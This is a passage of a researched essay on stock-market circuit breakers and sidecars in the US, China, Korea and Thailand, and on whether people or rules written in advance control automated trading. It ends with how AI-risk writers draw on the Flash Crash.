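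Still, both studies rest on two days from the same week. Prices might have fallen about as far without the rule, though perhaps not in seven minutes. Hui Chen, who helped develop the model, drew a more limited conclusion in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, Vereckey's article for the business school of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). China set narrower thresholds than the United States, and Chen thought it should have set wider ones because its share prices are more volatile.

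The Chinese halts affected the debate in the United States. In July 2016 a subcommittee of experts advising the SEC recommended moving the first US threshold back to about 10 percent, partly because selling in China had seemed to intensify as the market approached 7 percent. The exchanges kept the US threshold at 7 percent.

### The US halts of March 2020

The new US rule had taken effect in April 2013 and first stopped trading almost seven years later, as Covid-19 spread. The S&P 500 fell 7 percent on four days within ten:

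| Date in March 2020 | Time of the halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | Down 8.0 percent | Down 7.6 percent |
| Thursday 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | Down 9.6 percent | Down 9.5 percent |
| Monday 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | Down 12.2 percent | Down 12 percent |
| Wednesday 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | Down 9.8 percent | Down 5.2 percent |

On the first three days, the E-mini had already fallen by its 5 percent overnight limit before the share market opened, so traders expected a halt. On 16 March the halt came one second after the open, before most S&P 500 shares had completed their opening auctions. An index counts shares that have not yet opened at old prices, which can hide part of a fall. S&P Dow Jones Indices, which calculates the S&P 500, had reduced this problem after the late openings of 24 August 2015 by switching to prices from all venues.

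The halts worked technically. The main exchanges promptly stopped trading in more than 9,000 shares and funds, and every S&P 500 share was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. The main weakness was that CME in Chicago did not receive the processor's messages, so its staff had to stop the futures by hand. On each day NYSE staff opened a conference call with the other exchanges and regulators before the index reached 7 percent, and CME staff acted when they heard the halt announced. That took about a minute, and traders exchanged about 4,400 futures and options contracts during the four delays combined. Options exchanges also halted, but they had to cancel about 5,000 trades sent to the market's reporting system after the halts had begun.

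People therefore took part in the halts, but mainly to pass on a decision that the rule had already made.

### What the exchanges' study found

In September 2020 the SEC asked the exchanges and FINRA to study the four days with halts. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (MWCB) Working Group, which did the study, included advisers from BlackRock, Morgan Stanley and four large trading firms: Citadel Securities, Hudson River Trading, Jane Street and Virtu. So the group judging the halts included people who had run them or traded around them. It compared the four days with January 2020, when markets were calm, and with the other, turbulent days between 24 February and 1 May.

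One of the group's measures, how much the midpoint between the best bid and offer moved from one second to the next, was unusually high on the four days but dropped soon after trading resumed. The opening and reopening auctions together were about as large as January's opening auctions. After the reopening, more pauses came from shares hitting their upper price bands than their lower ones, which means many shares were rebounding. The group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm.

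The evidence that the halts calmed the market is weaker than that conclusion suggests. Three of the halts came in the first six minutes of the trading day, and prices usually settle after the open with or without a halt. In its conclusions, the group also compared the later calm with January, but its analysis showed that volatility in ordinary shares had fallen only to the level of the other turbulent days. Only exchange-traded funds came close to January's figures.

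The halt on 18 March is more informative because it came in the middle of the day, after two hours of gradual decline. In the minutes before it, the quantities on offer at the best prices were similar to January's for most groups of shares, which suggests that the market could still absorb orders. SEC staff had argued in 1998 that halts should be kept for falls so abrupt that liquidity might run out. By that standard, the 18 March halt seems unnecessary. Chen took a similar view of all four halts, telling Vereckey that he saw "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as the index approached the threshold.

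The exchanges also rejected the idea of a magnet effect at 7 or 13 percent, pointing out that on 11 March the index had fallen 6.07 percent without reaching 7. On each of the halt days it fell further after reopening but never reached 13 percent, so they thought prices were settling independently of the thresholds. The former member of the 2016 subcommittee who sat on the working group agreed that the threshold no longer needed to rise. But the magnet effect is the claim that prices fall faster as they near a threshold. Where prices end up afterwards is little evidence for or against it, and on 16 March there was only one second of trading before the halt to examine.

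### Other tests of the magnet effect

Researchers have used several methods, and they disagree partly because they measure different things.

| Study | Data | Result before the halt |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | E-mini trades, 2013 to 2020 | Volatility and trading volume rise as the threshold approaches |
| Dong and colleagues | Nine halts in six countries, March 2020 | Prices accelerate, but volume mostly falls |
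| World Federation of Exchanges | US trades and quotes, March 2020 | Traders hold back from aggressive trading |
| Clapham | 3,271 short interruptions in single shares on two European venues | No magnet effect |

Chen and colleagues measured how far the market was from the nearest threshold at each moment and checked whether trading changed as the distance shrank, so they did not have to rely only on actual halts. As the market approached a threshold, volatility rose at an increasing rate and large downward moves became more likely. These results match their model. But volatility also tends to rise in falling markets without halts, because bad news causes both the fall and the volatility. The data near the threshold are also limited. Between the start of the price bands and the exchanges' report, the S&P 500 fell 6 percent or more on only five days, all of them between 9 and 18 March 2020.

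Dong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, fitted the curve r = a + bt + ct² to returns in the minutes before each halt, where r is the return at time t and c shows whether the fall is speeding up or slowing down. They found a clear acceleration. This is not conclusive, because the sample contains only falls that reached a threshold. It leaves out falls that slowed down and stopped at 6 percent, so the remaining ones will tend to show acceleration even if traders ignore the rule. The drop in volume also fits poorly with a rush to sell, although prices can fall quickly on low volume if buyers leave.

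The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade body, found that prices were steadier and carried more information after the March 2020 halts. According to Investment Executive, it also found that the gap between bids and offers widened after reopening. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* also reports mixed results, using difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group affected by an event with the change in an unaffected group. Just after reopening, volatility was higher and the gap between bids and offers was wider, but people also traded more and bought more of the shares that had fallen furthest. That gives some support to the idea that a pause brings buyers back.

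*Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers* (Clapham 2018) had by far the largest sample, and found that trading slowed before the interruptions instead of speeding up. Those halts were short and covered one share at a time, so they are weak evidence about the closure of a whole market. The slowdown is consistent with the fund example above, in which a trader who expects only a brief, low-cost interruption prefers to wait.

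The evidence for a magnet effect is strongest where a second threshold was close to the first and ended the trading day, as in China. The evidence is weak for 15-minute halts with the next threshold 6 percentage points away. There have been too few market-wide halts to be confident of either conclusion, and nobody has seen how US traders behave near a 20 percent fall, where the market would close.

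Chen thinks price alone is a poor trigger and that regulators should look for direct signs of disorderly trading. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* proposes a halt when volatility, rather than price, reaches a set level. Either approach might have left the market open on 18 March 2020. But a rule based on signs of disorder would need a more complicated formula or human judgment, and traders would find it harder to predict a halt.

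### The permanent rule

The working group recommended making the 2012 thresholds permanent without changes. It had considered starting the rule at 9:45 a.m., or using a higher threshold just after the open, because three of the halts had come so early. It rejected both options because the first 15 minutes are often the most volatile of the day, and because important news could break at 9:29, too late for traders to prepare overnight.

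The group did ask for changes to arrangements related to the rule. In October 2020 CME widened its overnight limit on share-index futures from 5 to 7 percent, so that futures prices could show before the open whether a halt was likely. After a 7 or 13 percent halt, futures now restart five minutes before shares, which gives share traders a price to work from. The group also wanted more firms to take part in yearly tests, and an independent backup for the S&P 500 calculation, which it called a single point of failure. S&P Dow Jones Indices already ran three data centres, but none was independent of the company.

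The SEC first opened formal proceedings on the permanent rule with its *Order Instituting Proceedings To Determine Whether To Approve or Disapprove*. It approved the rule in 2022, about ten years after it had accepted the thresholds as a pilot.

The sell-off of November 2026 did not reach the first threshold. On Friday 20 November the S&P 500 closed down 3.7 percent at 6,910, as investors sold shares in artificial intelligence companies, according to La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 11/20/2026* (2026). A halt that day would have required a fall to about 6,674. The index lost 8.6 percent over the week, more than the 7 percent threshold, but the rule measures each day's fall from the previous day's close.

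### Crypto markets without a common halt

On 10 October 2025, crypto markets crashed, and they had no market-wide halt to interrupt the fall. Prices fell sharply after President Trump threatened a further 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods, and exchanges forcibly closed more than $19 billion of traders' positions within about a day, according to the data company CoinGlass. Many of these traders had bet mostly borrowed money. Someone who puts up $1,000 to hold $10,000 of bitcoin loses the whole $1,000 if the price falls 10 percent, so the exchange's computer sells before that happens. Each sale pushes the price down and can force the next one, much as stop-loss orders do in shares. A 15-minute halt might have given some traders time to add money, and buyers time to arrive. But crypto trades day and night on many separate exchanges, so it has no official close from which to measure a fall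 and no shared processor to announce a halt. If one exchange had stopped alone, sellers could have moved to the others.

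## Suspending only the computers' orders: New York from 1988, Seoul and Bangkok in 2026

A market-wide halt stops people and computers alike. A sidecar delays or suspends only program trading, in which a computer sends orders for many shares together; all other orders continue. It comes closer than any other trading rule to stopping computers while letting people trade, but it stops only some of them. Market makers' programs that quote prices for a single share keep running, as do programs that trade futures.

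The rule targets index arbitrage, which spreads a fall in futures prices to the share market through a burst of basket orders. A sidecar delays those orders to give other buyers time to arrive.

### New York's sidecar and collar

The NYSE's sidecar of 1988 took effect when the S&P 500 future fell 12 points from its previous close. The exchange held program orders in a separate file for five minutes, then matched the buy orders with the sell orders. If program orders for a company's stock totaled 80,000 shares to sell and 50,000 to buy, the exchange matched 50,000 shares, and the specialist on the floor had to find buyers for only the other 30,000.

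In 1990 the exchange added a second curb, the collar, which applied only to index arbitrage. Once the Dow had moved 50 points in a day, arbitrage traders could sell shares in a falling market only at a price higher than the last different price. Because someone else had to push the price up first, their own orders could not drive it down step by step. In a rising market, they could buy only at a price lower than the last different price.

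Traders could get around the sidecar. It applied only to program orders sent through the exchange's electronic order system, so a firm could give its list of shares to floor brokers instead. The firm could also sell futures, which the rule did not cover.

Both triggers were set in points, so like the market-wide triggers, they shrank in percentage terms as share prices rose. Twelve points was about 4 percent of the S&P 500 in October 1988 and about 1 percent by early 1999. Fifty points on the Dow was almost 2 percent in 1990 and about half a percent by early 1999, so ordinary movements set off the curbs.

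On 27 October 1997 the S&P 500 future must have passed the sidecar's trigger long before the first market-wide halt, but the sidecar did not prevent either of that day's two halts. One afternoon is weak evidence about whether sidecars prevent halts.

According to *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high* (Lee, 2026), the United States dropped the sidecar in 1999 after the SEC found that trading halts could undermine price discovery, the process by which trading brings prices into line with news. The NYSE kept the collar until 2007, with a trigger of 2 percent instead of 50 points.

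### How Korea's sidecar works

South Korea introduced its sidecar in 1996 and has used the present version since 2001. The KOSPI 200 future follows 200 of the largest companies in the KOSPI, the country's main share index. If the future moves at least 5 percent from its previous close and stays there for one minute, the Korea Exchange suspends program sales after a fall, or program purchases after a rise, for five minutes. Other orders and futures trading continue.

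The KOSDAQ, a second market with many smaller companies, has a stricter test. Its future must move at least 6 percent and its share index at least 3 percent in the same direction, and both moves must last one minute.

On 20 November 2026 the KOSPI 200 future had a reference price of 796.00, so the sidecar's trigger was 5 percent lower, at 756.20. The sidecar began at 11:54 a.m., with the future at 755.84, according to *코스피 이어 코스닥도 매도 사이드카 발동…삼전닉스 급락* in the Korean daily Segye Ilbo.

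Suppose that at that moment the shares were still worth 765 index points. An arbitrage trader would want to buy the future at 755.84 and sell the shares at 765, for a gain of about 9 points. The sidecar blocks the sale of shares, so the trader has little reason to buy the future. For five minutes this removes a seller from the share market but also a buyer from the futures market, and the future may fall further. The price gap can then be wider when program trading resumes than when it stopped.

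### A sidecar and then a halt, 28 July 2026

Korea also halts the whole market when the KOSPI has been down at least 8, 15 or 20 percent for one minute. On Tuesday 28 July, a halt followed a sidecar. NewsTomato's *코스피 8% 급락에 서킷브레이커 발동…올해 들어 8번째* (2026) gives the time of the halt and the index level, which implies a previous close of 6,755.75 and an 8 percent trigger of about 6,215.

| Time | What happens |
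|---|---|
| Shortly after 9:00 a.m. | The market opens sharply lower. The future stays at least 5 percent down for a minute, and the exchange suspends program sales. |
| Five minutes later | Program sales resume. Other investors have been able to sell throughout. |
| 10:12:43 at the latest | The KOSPI falls below about 6,215 and stays there. |
| 10:13:43 | The index is at 6,213.51, down 8.02 percent. The exchange stops trading in every share on the main market for 20 minutes. |
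| 10:33:43 | The exchange collects orders for ten minutes, to trade them at a single price. |
| About 10:44 | Normal trading resumes. |

The restart times in the table follow from the rule described in 세계일보's *코스피, 8%대 급락에 서킷브레이커…20분간 매매중단후 재개*. During the 20 minutes, traders may cancel orders but may not enter new ones. US rules let traders prepare purchases during a halt, but in Korea they have to wait until the last ten minutes before trading restarts.

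The sidecar suspended program sales for only five of the roughly 74 minutes between the opening and the halt, and it did not stop the fall. For most of that time, programs could sell as freely as anyone else. Finding out whether people or programs did more of the selling would require splitting the orders by type, minute by minute.

The next day, according to Lee, a sidecar again followed heavy early losses, and the losses then deepened. The exchange halted the market at 12:31 p.m.

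### The record of 2026

Sidecars were once rare. The KOSPI had three in 2025, according to *"올해만 68번 울렸다"···30년 된 '사이드카' 무용론 확산* (박, 2026). The old record was 26, set during the 2008 financial crisis.

| Period | KOSPI sidecars | KOSDAQ sidecars |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 26 | 19 |
| 2026, to 30 July | 43 | 29 |
| 2026, to 23 September | 49 | 32 |
| 2026, to 27 November | 62 | 41 |

The September figures and the KOSDAQ count for 2008 come from Im's *Do South Korea's sidecars still serve purpose?* (2026). The KOSPI's 62 is more than the 60 in the previous 24 years combined, according to the business news site 이데일리's *하루 만에 4700선 밀린 코스피…올해 사이드카, 24년치 넘었다* (2026). The broadcaster SBS reported a total of 103 for both markets as of 27 November in *코스닥 상승세 강해져 5%대 급등…매수 사이드카 발동*, which leaves 41 for the KOSDAQ.

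By late November, the KOSPI had had a sidecar on more than a quarter of its trading days. Of the 49 by 23 August, 24 had suspended purchases when the market was rising and 25 had suspended sales, according to 이데일리's *사이드카가 일상이 된 증시* (2026). There were none between 20 August and 13 October.

Press counts of the market-wide halts differ by one. NewsTomato called the KOSPI's halt of 28 July the eighth of the year, while The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026) gave that number to the halt of 29 July. By the halt of 6 November, The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026) counted ten that year and Segye Ilbo counted eleven. Segye Ilbo also called the November halt the 17th in the KOSPI's history, which implies only six before 2026.

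The first halts came on 4 and 9 March, as the war in Iran raised oil prices and hurt South Korea, which imports its energy, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame (2026). Later falls followed doubts about spending on artificial intelligence, which pushed down shares in Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix, the two chipmakers that dominate the Korean market.

On 6 November the order was reversed, and the market-wide halt came before any sidecar on the KOSPI market. The halt began at 9:03:33 a.m., when the KOSPI was already down 8.52 percent. *코스피 5000선 붕괴…8% 폭락에 서킷브레이커 발동*, on HeadTopics, puts the KOSPI sidecar at 9:34. HeadTopics reposts news automatically and is not always accurate, but the time is plausible because the halt and the ten-minute auction would have ended at about 9:33:30. If it is right, the exchange suspended program trading for five minutes within a minute of ending the half-hour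 stop for all traders.

### What prices did after a sidecar

Segye Ilbo's business column *사이드카 효과 있는거 맞아?* covers what happened after three of July's sidecars. The table adds some other days for which the KOSPI's later course is known.

| Day in 2026 | Direction of the sidecar | KOSPI around that time | Later the same day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 July | Sales | Down more than 4 percent | Market-wide halt |
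| 16 July | Sales | – | Down 6.37 percent |
| 24 July | Sales | – | Down 5.72 percent |
| 28 July | Sales | – | Market-wide halt |
| 29 July | Sales | – | Market-wide halt |
| 15 October | Sales | Down 5.05 percent | Market-wide halt |
| 20 November | Sales | – | Closed down 5.21 percent |
| 23 November | Sales | Down 5.11 percent | Low of 5.8 percent down, then 3.19 percent down near the close |
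| 24 November | Purchases | Up 5.6 percent | Up more than 6 percent |

The index level for 15 October comes from The Korea Times' *KRX activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026), and Silva (2026) reports the halt in *How Kospi Circuit Breakers Halt Trading*. The figures for 20 and 23 November are from IBTimes Australia's *Kospi Tumbles Over 3% as AI Sell-Off Triggers Sidecar Halt* (2026). The 5.6 percent figure for 24 November is from The Korea Times' *KRX activates buy-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp rise* (2026).

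The table overstates how often a sidecar fails, because newspapers write about the days when things went wrong. Four of its nine sidecars came before a market-wide halt. By 25 November the KOSPI had had 33 sidecars on sales, according to HeadTopics' *코스피 사이드카 102회 발동, 30년 만에 기록적 변동성 장세*, and 11 market-wide halts. On 6 November the halt came first, so at most ten of the 33 sidecars came before one.

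Most falls of 5 percent would stop short of 8 percent even without a sidecar, so stopping short does not show that the sidecar worked. On 23 November prices steadied after the suspension and recovered about two-fifths of the day's loss, but the recovery took nearly four hours and may have had nothing to do with a five-minute delay.

A fairer test would compare days when the future barely met the condition with days when it barely missed, for example because it was down 5 percent for 50 seconds instead of 60. The two groups should be alike except for the suspension, so if prices moved less in the first group over the next ten or thirty minutes, the difference would be due to the sidecar. There were too few cases for this test before 2026, but the total on the KOSPI has more than doubled since the year began.

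### The argument over the Korean rule

Critics told Lee that information and unfilled orders build up during the five minutes and then reach the market together. Suppose programs want to sell 2,000 shares of a company each minute, so that 10,000 are waiting after five minutes. If new bids for 12,000 shares have arrived by then, the market can absorb the sales and the delay has helped. If new bids for only 4,000 have arrived, the other 6,000 shares sell at lower and lower prices, and the price drops all at once even though the rule was meant to soften the fall.

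New York's rule dealt with part of this by matching program purchases with program sales at the end of the delay. Korea's rule suspends program orders in only one direction, so when program sales are suspended, program buyers can keep trading with other sellers and may be gone when the program sales resume.

Another complaint is that the magnet effect leads investors to rush in program orders as the future nears the 5 percent threshold. But they have less to fear than before a market-wide halt, because a fund that is too late can wait five minutes or enter its most urgent sales by hand. The effect is therefore probably small in Korea, unless traders fear that a halt at 8 percent will soon follow.

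The most common criticism is that a five-minute halt cannot change the direction of a market, and the days in July are consistent with this. Im adds that the trigger measures only the size and length of a move, so it cannot distinguish a real threat to the market from a brief gap between futures and shares or one large basket order. A securities firm official quoted in 세계일보's *역대 최다 발동에 실효성 의심 받는 '증시 안전망'* objected that the rule also blocks program orders that close price gaps or protect investors against losses, which removes money from the market when it is most needed.

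Among the rule's defenders, Shin Se-don, an emeritus professor of economics at Sookmyung Women's University, told Lee that prices had overheated and "some correction was inevitable". On that view the sidecar did not fail in July, because no trading rule should stop a justified fall. The argument is reasonable, but it also implies that the rule does little against a broad sell-off. Ko Tae-bong, head of research at iM Securities, warned that scrapping a safeguard because of one unusual market might make a later shock more harmful.

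Others defend the sidecar because they think the Korean market needs more protection than the American one. Small investors do a large part of the trading in Korea, and when prices fall, brokers sell the shares of customers who bought with borrowed money and can no longer cover their loans. But a sidecar holds back only program orders, which may not include these forced sales.

The Korea Exchange has resisted calls to abolish the sidecar. It told 박 that the sidecar exists to block shocks passing between futures and shares, and that it would improve the rule if necessary. This aim is narrower than calming the whole market, and it is a fairer standard for judging the rule. Even if shares keep falling because investors want to sell them, the sidecar may still have slowed the spillover from futures.

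The most specific reform comes from an earlier report by the Korea Capital Market Institute, a research body, which Segye Ilbo summarised. It found that non-arbitrage program trading, basket orders that do not exploit a gap between futures and shares, tends to reduce price swings within the day. It proposed two alternatives:

- Exempt non-arbitrage orders from the sidecar.
- Suspend program orders only when they push in the same direction as the market and so add to the swing.

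The first would let hedging continue, but it would also let a fund sell shares in 200 companies at once. An average over ordinary days may not show what such orders do in a crash. The second is closer to the harm the rule is meant to prevent, but the exchange would have to measure the direction of program trading in real time, and traders would find the trigger harder to predict.

Other markets have alternatives to suspension. In Hong Kong, when a major share is about to trade too far from its price five minutes earlier, trading continues for five minutes within a price band. Japan slows the matching of orders when prices change abruptly. Both methods apply equally to people and programs, so neither requires telling them apart.

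Lee Hyo-sup of the institute expected sidecars to become rarer after regulators reformed exchange-traded funds based on a single company's shares, a change planned for the end of July. He seemed to be right for nearly two months after 20 August, but the KOSPI then had 13 more sidecars between 13 October and 25 November. The exchange was still using the 2001 thresholds in late November.

### Bangkok's request to its members

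Thailand tried a much longer suspension on 4 March 2026, the same day as Korea's first halt of the year. The Stock Exchange of Thailand stopped trading in shares at 12:18 p.m., when its index was down 117.52 points, or 8.01 percent, according to the Thai news site MGR Online (2026). It also stopped index futures, index options and futures on single shares, so sellers could not move to those contracts. The halt ran into the midday break at 12:30, and shares reopened for the afternoon session at the usual time.

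The exchange then asked its member brokers to withhold program trading orders from the reopening until the close. In Seoul the exchange's own computers suspend the orders, so no broker can ignore the rule. In Bangkok the measure relied on staff at each firm to switch off their programs or refuse their clients' orders.

A firm had reasons not to comply. If its competitors did, it alone could trade on the gaps between futures and share prices, at a larger profit than usual. A client with a basket of shares to sell might also go to another broker that would still accept the order. But brokers depend on the exchange for access to the market, and refusing a public request on such a day would have been awkward. It is unclear how many firms complied. The exchange could settle this by publishing each member's program orders for that afternoon.

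Without those figures, the afternoon's prices are not enough to tell what happens when people trade without programs for hours. If the index steadied, the morning's halt or a change in the news could explain it as well as the request could. A longer suspension is also more disruptive than a five-minute one. A fund that needs to sell shares in 50 companies must enter the orders one at a time, and arbitrage traders cannot easily bring futures and shares back into line. Anyone who obeys the request is certain to face these difficulties, but the benefit depends on how many others obey.

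## Do the halts show human override or only automatic limits?

On 4 March 2026, officials at the Stock Exchange of Thailand decided to restrict automated trading that day by asking members to hold back program orders, and staff at each broker had to carry out the request. Few of the measures introduced since 1988 depend so much on people. Usually people choose a threshold months or years ahead and a computer applies it. Whether people still control the market depends partly on how much time they have. They have done almost nothing during the few seconds of a sudden fall, but they have cancelled thousands of trades by the same evening and rewritten the rules over the following years.

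### The case for human override

Exchange officials decided which computer-made trades to cancel, and so who would bear the losses. They cancelled thousands after the Flash Crash, and more after the price bands went wrong in 2024. After Knight's failure they let nearly all the trades stand, which almost bankrupted the firm.

People can also repeal the rules. China's regulator suspended the country's market-wide halt on its fourth trading day. The SEC ran the US price bands as a trial for six years before making them permanent, and it later rejected an amendment the exchanges wanted. Trading firms had to adapt to each change because their programs could not keep trading under the old rule.

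People still make some decisions on the spot. Main exchanges halt shares for company news almost every day, and under the overnight rules their staff decide on every halt in a share. The fault of 3 June 2024 is probably the best example, because the automatic limits were the problem and the processor's operators had to correct them.

Defenders of this view can add that an automatic pause often exists to give people time. A news article reposted by the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on failures of automated systems, says the five-second pause in E-mini trading gave traders time to notice that prices were too low and to buy by hand. Only a few people can have reacted that quickly. Another article in the database says that over the next few minutes, firms came to see the low prices as a chance to buy, and trading systems came back into use. This slower return fits what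 firms told the CFTC and SEC staffs. At many firms, a person had to decide that the market was safe before the programs restarted.

### The case for automatic limits

In the fastest part of each event, automatic controls stopped automated trading. CME's computer suspended the E-mini before anyone could have given the order. Under the price bands, an exchange must declare a pause once a limit state has lasted 15 seconds. Stops that depended on people came much later. Knight's orders ran for 45 minutes while its staff searched for the fault, and Citigroup's trader took almost 14 minutes to cancel a mistaken basket.

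Some of the discretion is mainly nominal. In the summer of 2014 the exchanges never used their power to pause shares stuck in straddle states, and in March 2020 CME staff only carried out by hand what the rule already required.

A halt also leaves earlier losses where they are, and cancelling trades afterwards makes up for only the worst of them.

Automated trading remains widespread. The London School of Economics cites estimates that programs now conduct between 60 and 70 percent of trades. The estimates are undated, and the markets they cover are unspecified. They are also hard to compare with the "half or more" of US share volume that Schapiro attributed to high-frequency traders in 2010, because algorithmic trading is a wider category that includes, for example, a fund's program for selling a large holding in small pieces. Still, neither figure suggests that automated trading has declined.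 The US reforms after 2010 put checks on automated orders without trying to reduce their number, and the CFTC withdrew its most demanding proposal.

Sudden crashes have continued too. An opinion article in Fortune (2017) lists crashes in US Treasury bonds in October 2014, the dollar in March 2015, shares in August 2015 and silver in July 2017. Min and Borch, who study the automation of financial markets, consider such events frequent enough to make crashes between algorithms an ever-present danger. Three of Fortune's four cases happened outside the share market, where the price bands don't apply. They show how narrow the protection is, but they aren't evidence that the bands failed. The article's proposal, that exchanges make flash crashes too expensive for the firms responsible, would change those firms' incentives beforehand instead of stopping a fall once it had begun.

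### Control by rules set in advance

The two cases largely describe different moments, so both can be true. They can be combined in a third interpretation, in which people have shifted from exercising control during trading to exercising it when they write the rules. There is good evidence for this. The SEC expected the price bands to replace NYSE's manual auctions for fast-moving shares, and the 2010 guidelines for cancelling trades left officials less to decide on the day.

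It is reasonable for people to set the rules in advance rather than decide in the moment, when they may have one second and can at most press a button. Given six months, they can simulate a rule on old data, consider who would lose by it and read the objections. The table shows who acts under each device, and how fast.

| Device | Trigger | Who or what decides | Reaction time | What people can undo | What changed afterwards |
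|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CME's Stop Logic, 2010 | Stop-loss orders about to move the price too far | CME's computer | Immediate | Waiting orders | Pauses for single shares began within weeks |
| Price band and trading pause | A quote stays at the edge of the band | Exchange computers, under a fixed rule | Band at once, pause after 15 seconds | Waiting orders and trades at clearly wrong prices | New rules for the opening (2016) and for reopening (2017) |
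| US market-wide halt | S&P 500 down 7, 13 or 20 percent | The processor | About a second for shares, a minute for futures in 2020 | Waiting orders | Thresholds made permanent in 2022 |
| Korean sidecar | KOSPI 200 future moves 5 percent for a minute | The exchange's computers | One minute | No completed trade | Thresholds unchanged since 2001 |
| Knight's router, 2012 | No working limit | Knight's staff and NYSE | 45 minutes | Trades in six stocks | A penalty, an outside review and more kill switches |
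| Exchange kill switch | A firm passes its limit or asks for a stop | The firm, or a clearing firm it has authorised | Immediate at a limit, otherwise as fast as staff act | Open orders | NYSE proposed its own version in 2020 |
| Cancelled trades | A price far from normal | Exchange officials | Hours on 6 May 2010 | Completed trades | Fixed guidelines from September 2010 |
| US overnight halt | Staff think that trading requires it | Staff at the main exchange | No set time | Not yet tested | No record by early December 2026 |

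Writing rules in advance gives people control only if they can roughly predict what a rule will do and can fix it when they are wrong. Their predictions have had mixed success. The price bands caused far more pauses in smaller companies' shares than the SEC had expected, and a rule that China's regulator introduced to calm the market closed it twice in a week.

Regulators and exchanges have fixed rules quickly after a public crisis but slowly when a rule merely worked badly. The SEC approved the first single-share pauses five weeks after the Flash Crash, and China dropped its halt within hours of the second closure. But the faulty opening reference price stayed in the US plan for more than three years, and the exchanges took over two years to change the reopening rules after 24 August 2015. They also let the point triggers of 1988 go out of date for eight years. During such delays, computers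 apply rules that the people responsible for them already know are faulty.

Rules set in advance also miss problems that rule-makers did not foresee. Knight's account limit was unconnected and Citigroup's baskets in London had no limit, so in both cases somebody had to notice the problem and stop it manually. Control has therefore shifted from people to rules for sudden price moves, the failure that regulators have studied most. For other failures, people still have to act at the time, and they have a poor record of doing so quickly.

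### Meaningful human control in two of the cases

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), philosophers who study automated weapons, argue in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that a person's presence "in the loop" is not enough for meaningful control. Someone who pushes a button by reflex when a light comes on causes the result but has neither the information nor the options to control it. CME's staff were in much the same position in March 2020 when they stopped futures trading on hearing that shares had halted, though this was the right response.

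On this account, control instead has two necessary conditions. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts around it. The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and that others may rightly hold that person responsible for its effects. A system can meet both conditions and still serve a bad purpose, so control in this sense does not guarantee a good result.

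The paper defines tracking precisely by borrowing from the philosopher Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which is based on what would happen if the facts were different. Its example is a program that sorted photographs of wolves and huskies correctly, but only because most of the wolves stood in snow. The program would have labeled a husky in snow a wolf, because it was tracking the background instead of the animal.

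The price bands have a milder form of this fault. They are meant to prevent trades at prices caused by a brief lack of buyers while letting prices move to a new level on news. But they limit how far a price can move from its five-minute average, whatever the cause, so they stop both kinds of fall in the same way.

The auction after the pause corrects some of this, because people who have read the news can help set the new price. The pause and auction together serve the purpose better than the band alone. The 2014 figures suggest that they did so more reliably for large companies than for small ones. On the morning in 2024 when the bands were faulty, the system served no useful purpose in the affected shares.

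The price bands do fairly well on tracing. The exchanges wrote the plan in public, answered objections and must report on it every year, and the SEC can reject changes to it, so an investor with a complaint knows whom to blame. Tracing is weaker where a committee shares the responsibility, and the committee did not explain some of its own worst figures.

Knight's router clearly fails on tracking. It kept trading after a customer's order was complete, so it was responding neither to the customer's reasons nor to the status of the order.

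Tracing is harder to judge. The paper compares it to drunk driving: a driver too drunk to control the car is still responsible because of the earlier decision to drink. Knight's decisions to keep the old code and not to retest it were similar, and the SEC fined the firm largely for missing precautions of this kind. But tracing, in the paper's account, should ensure that somebody is able and motivated to prevent an accident, as well as identify who is to blame afterward. The paper describes a gap in responsibility that opens when programmers know a machine's limits but leave responsibility to its users, who accept it but overestimate the machine. Knight came close to that, because its managers vouched for controls they had never examined for a failure of the router itself.

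On this account, the price bands come closer to meaningful human control than Knight's router did, even though nobody operates the bands when they take effect and many people were trying to fix the router. This supports the idea that people can exercise control through rules written beforehand.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite critics of autonomous weapons, including Peter Asaro, who would not accept this because they think a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. By a similar standard, nearly all modern trading would be outside human control, and so would the halts. But the critics proposed their standard for decisions to kill, and it is a demanding one for a purchase of 100 shares. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use the example of an aircraft's collision-avoidance system. In a split-second emergency, the pilot normally defers to the system but may override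 it. The pilot's main duty comes earlier, in checking that the system will allow the right action when the time comes. US brokers have a similar duty to review their controls every year, and Knight carried it out badly.

### What writers on AI risk draw from these events

The Flash Crash has become a standard example in writing about the dangers of AI. Borch warns that many observers mention it mainly to create suspense and then drop it. The example is more useful when writers specify which part of the event applies to AI.

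In *Superintelligence*, a philosophy book about machines that exceed human abilities, Bostrom (2014) points out that automation also helped to resolve the crash. Stop Logic could act in time because its designers had foreseen events too fast for people to handle. Bostrom argues from this that safety functions should be built in beforehand, instead of relying on people to supervise a running system. The timing of the E-mini's recovery supports his point, though many shares kept falling after the pause.

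*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats the crash as a precedent for losing control gradually. The collapse took minutes, but the move to automated trading that made it possible took years. That part of the comparison holds up well, since NYSE trading times fell from seconds to fractions of a second between 2005 and 2009 without any single decision to automate the market. The paper acknowledges that the crash cost no lives and no human autonomy. The crash therefore shows how dependence on automation can build up unnoticed, but it is a weak precedent for a loss that people cannot reverse.

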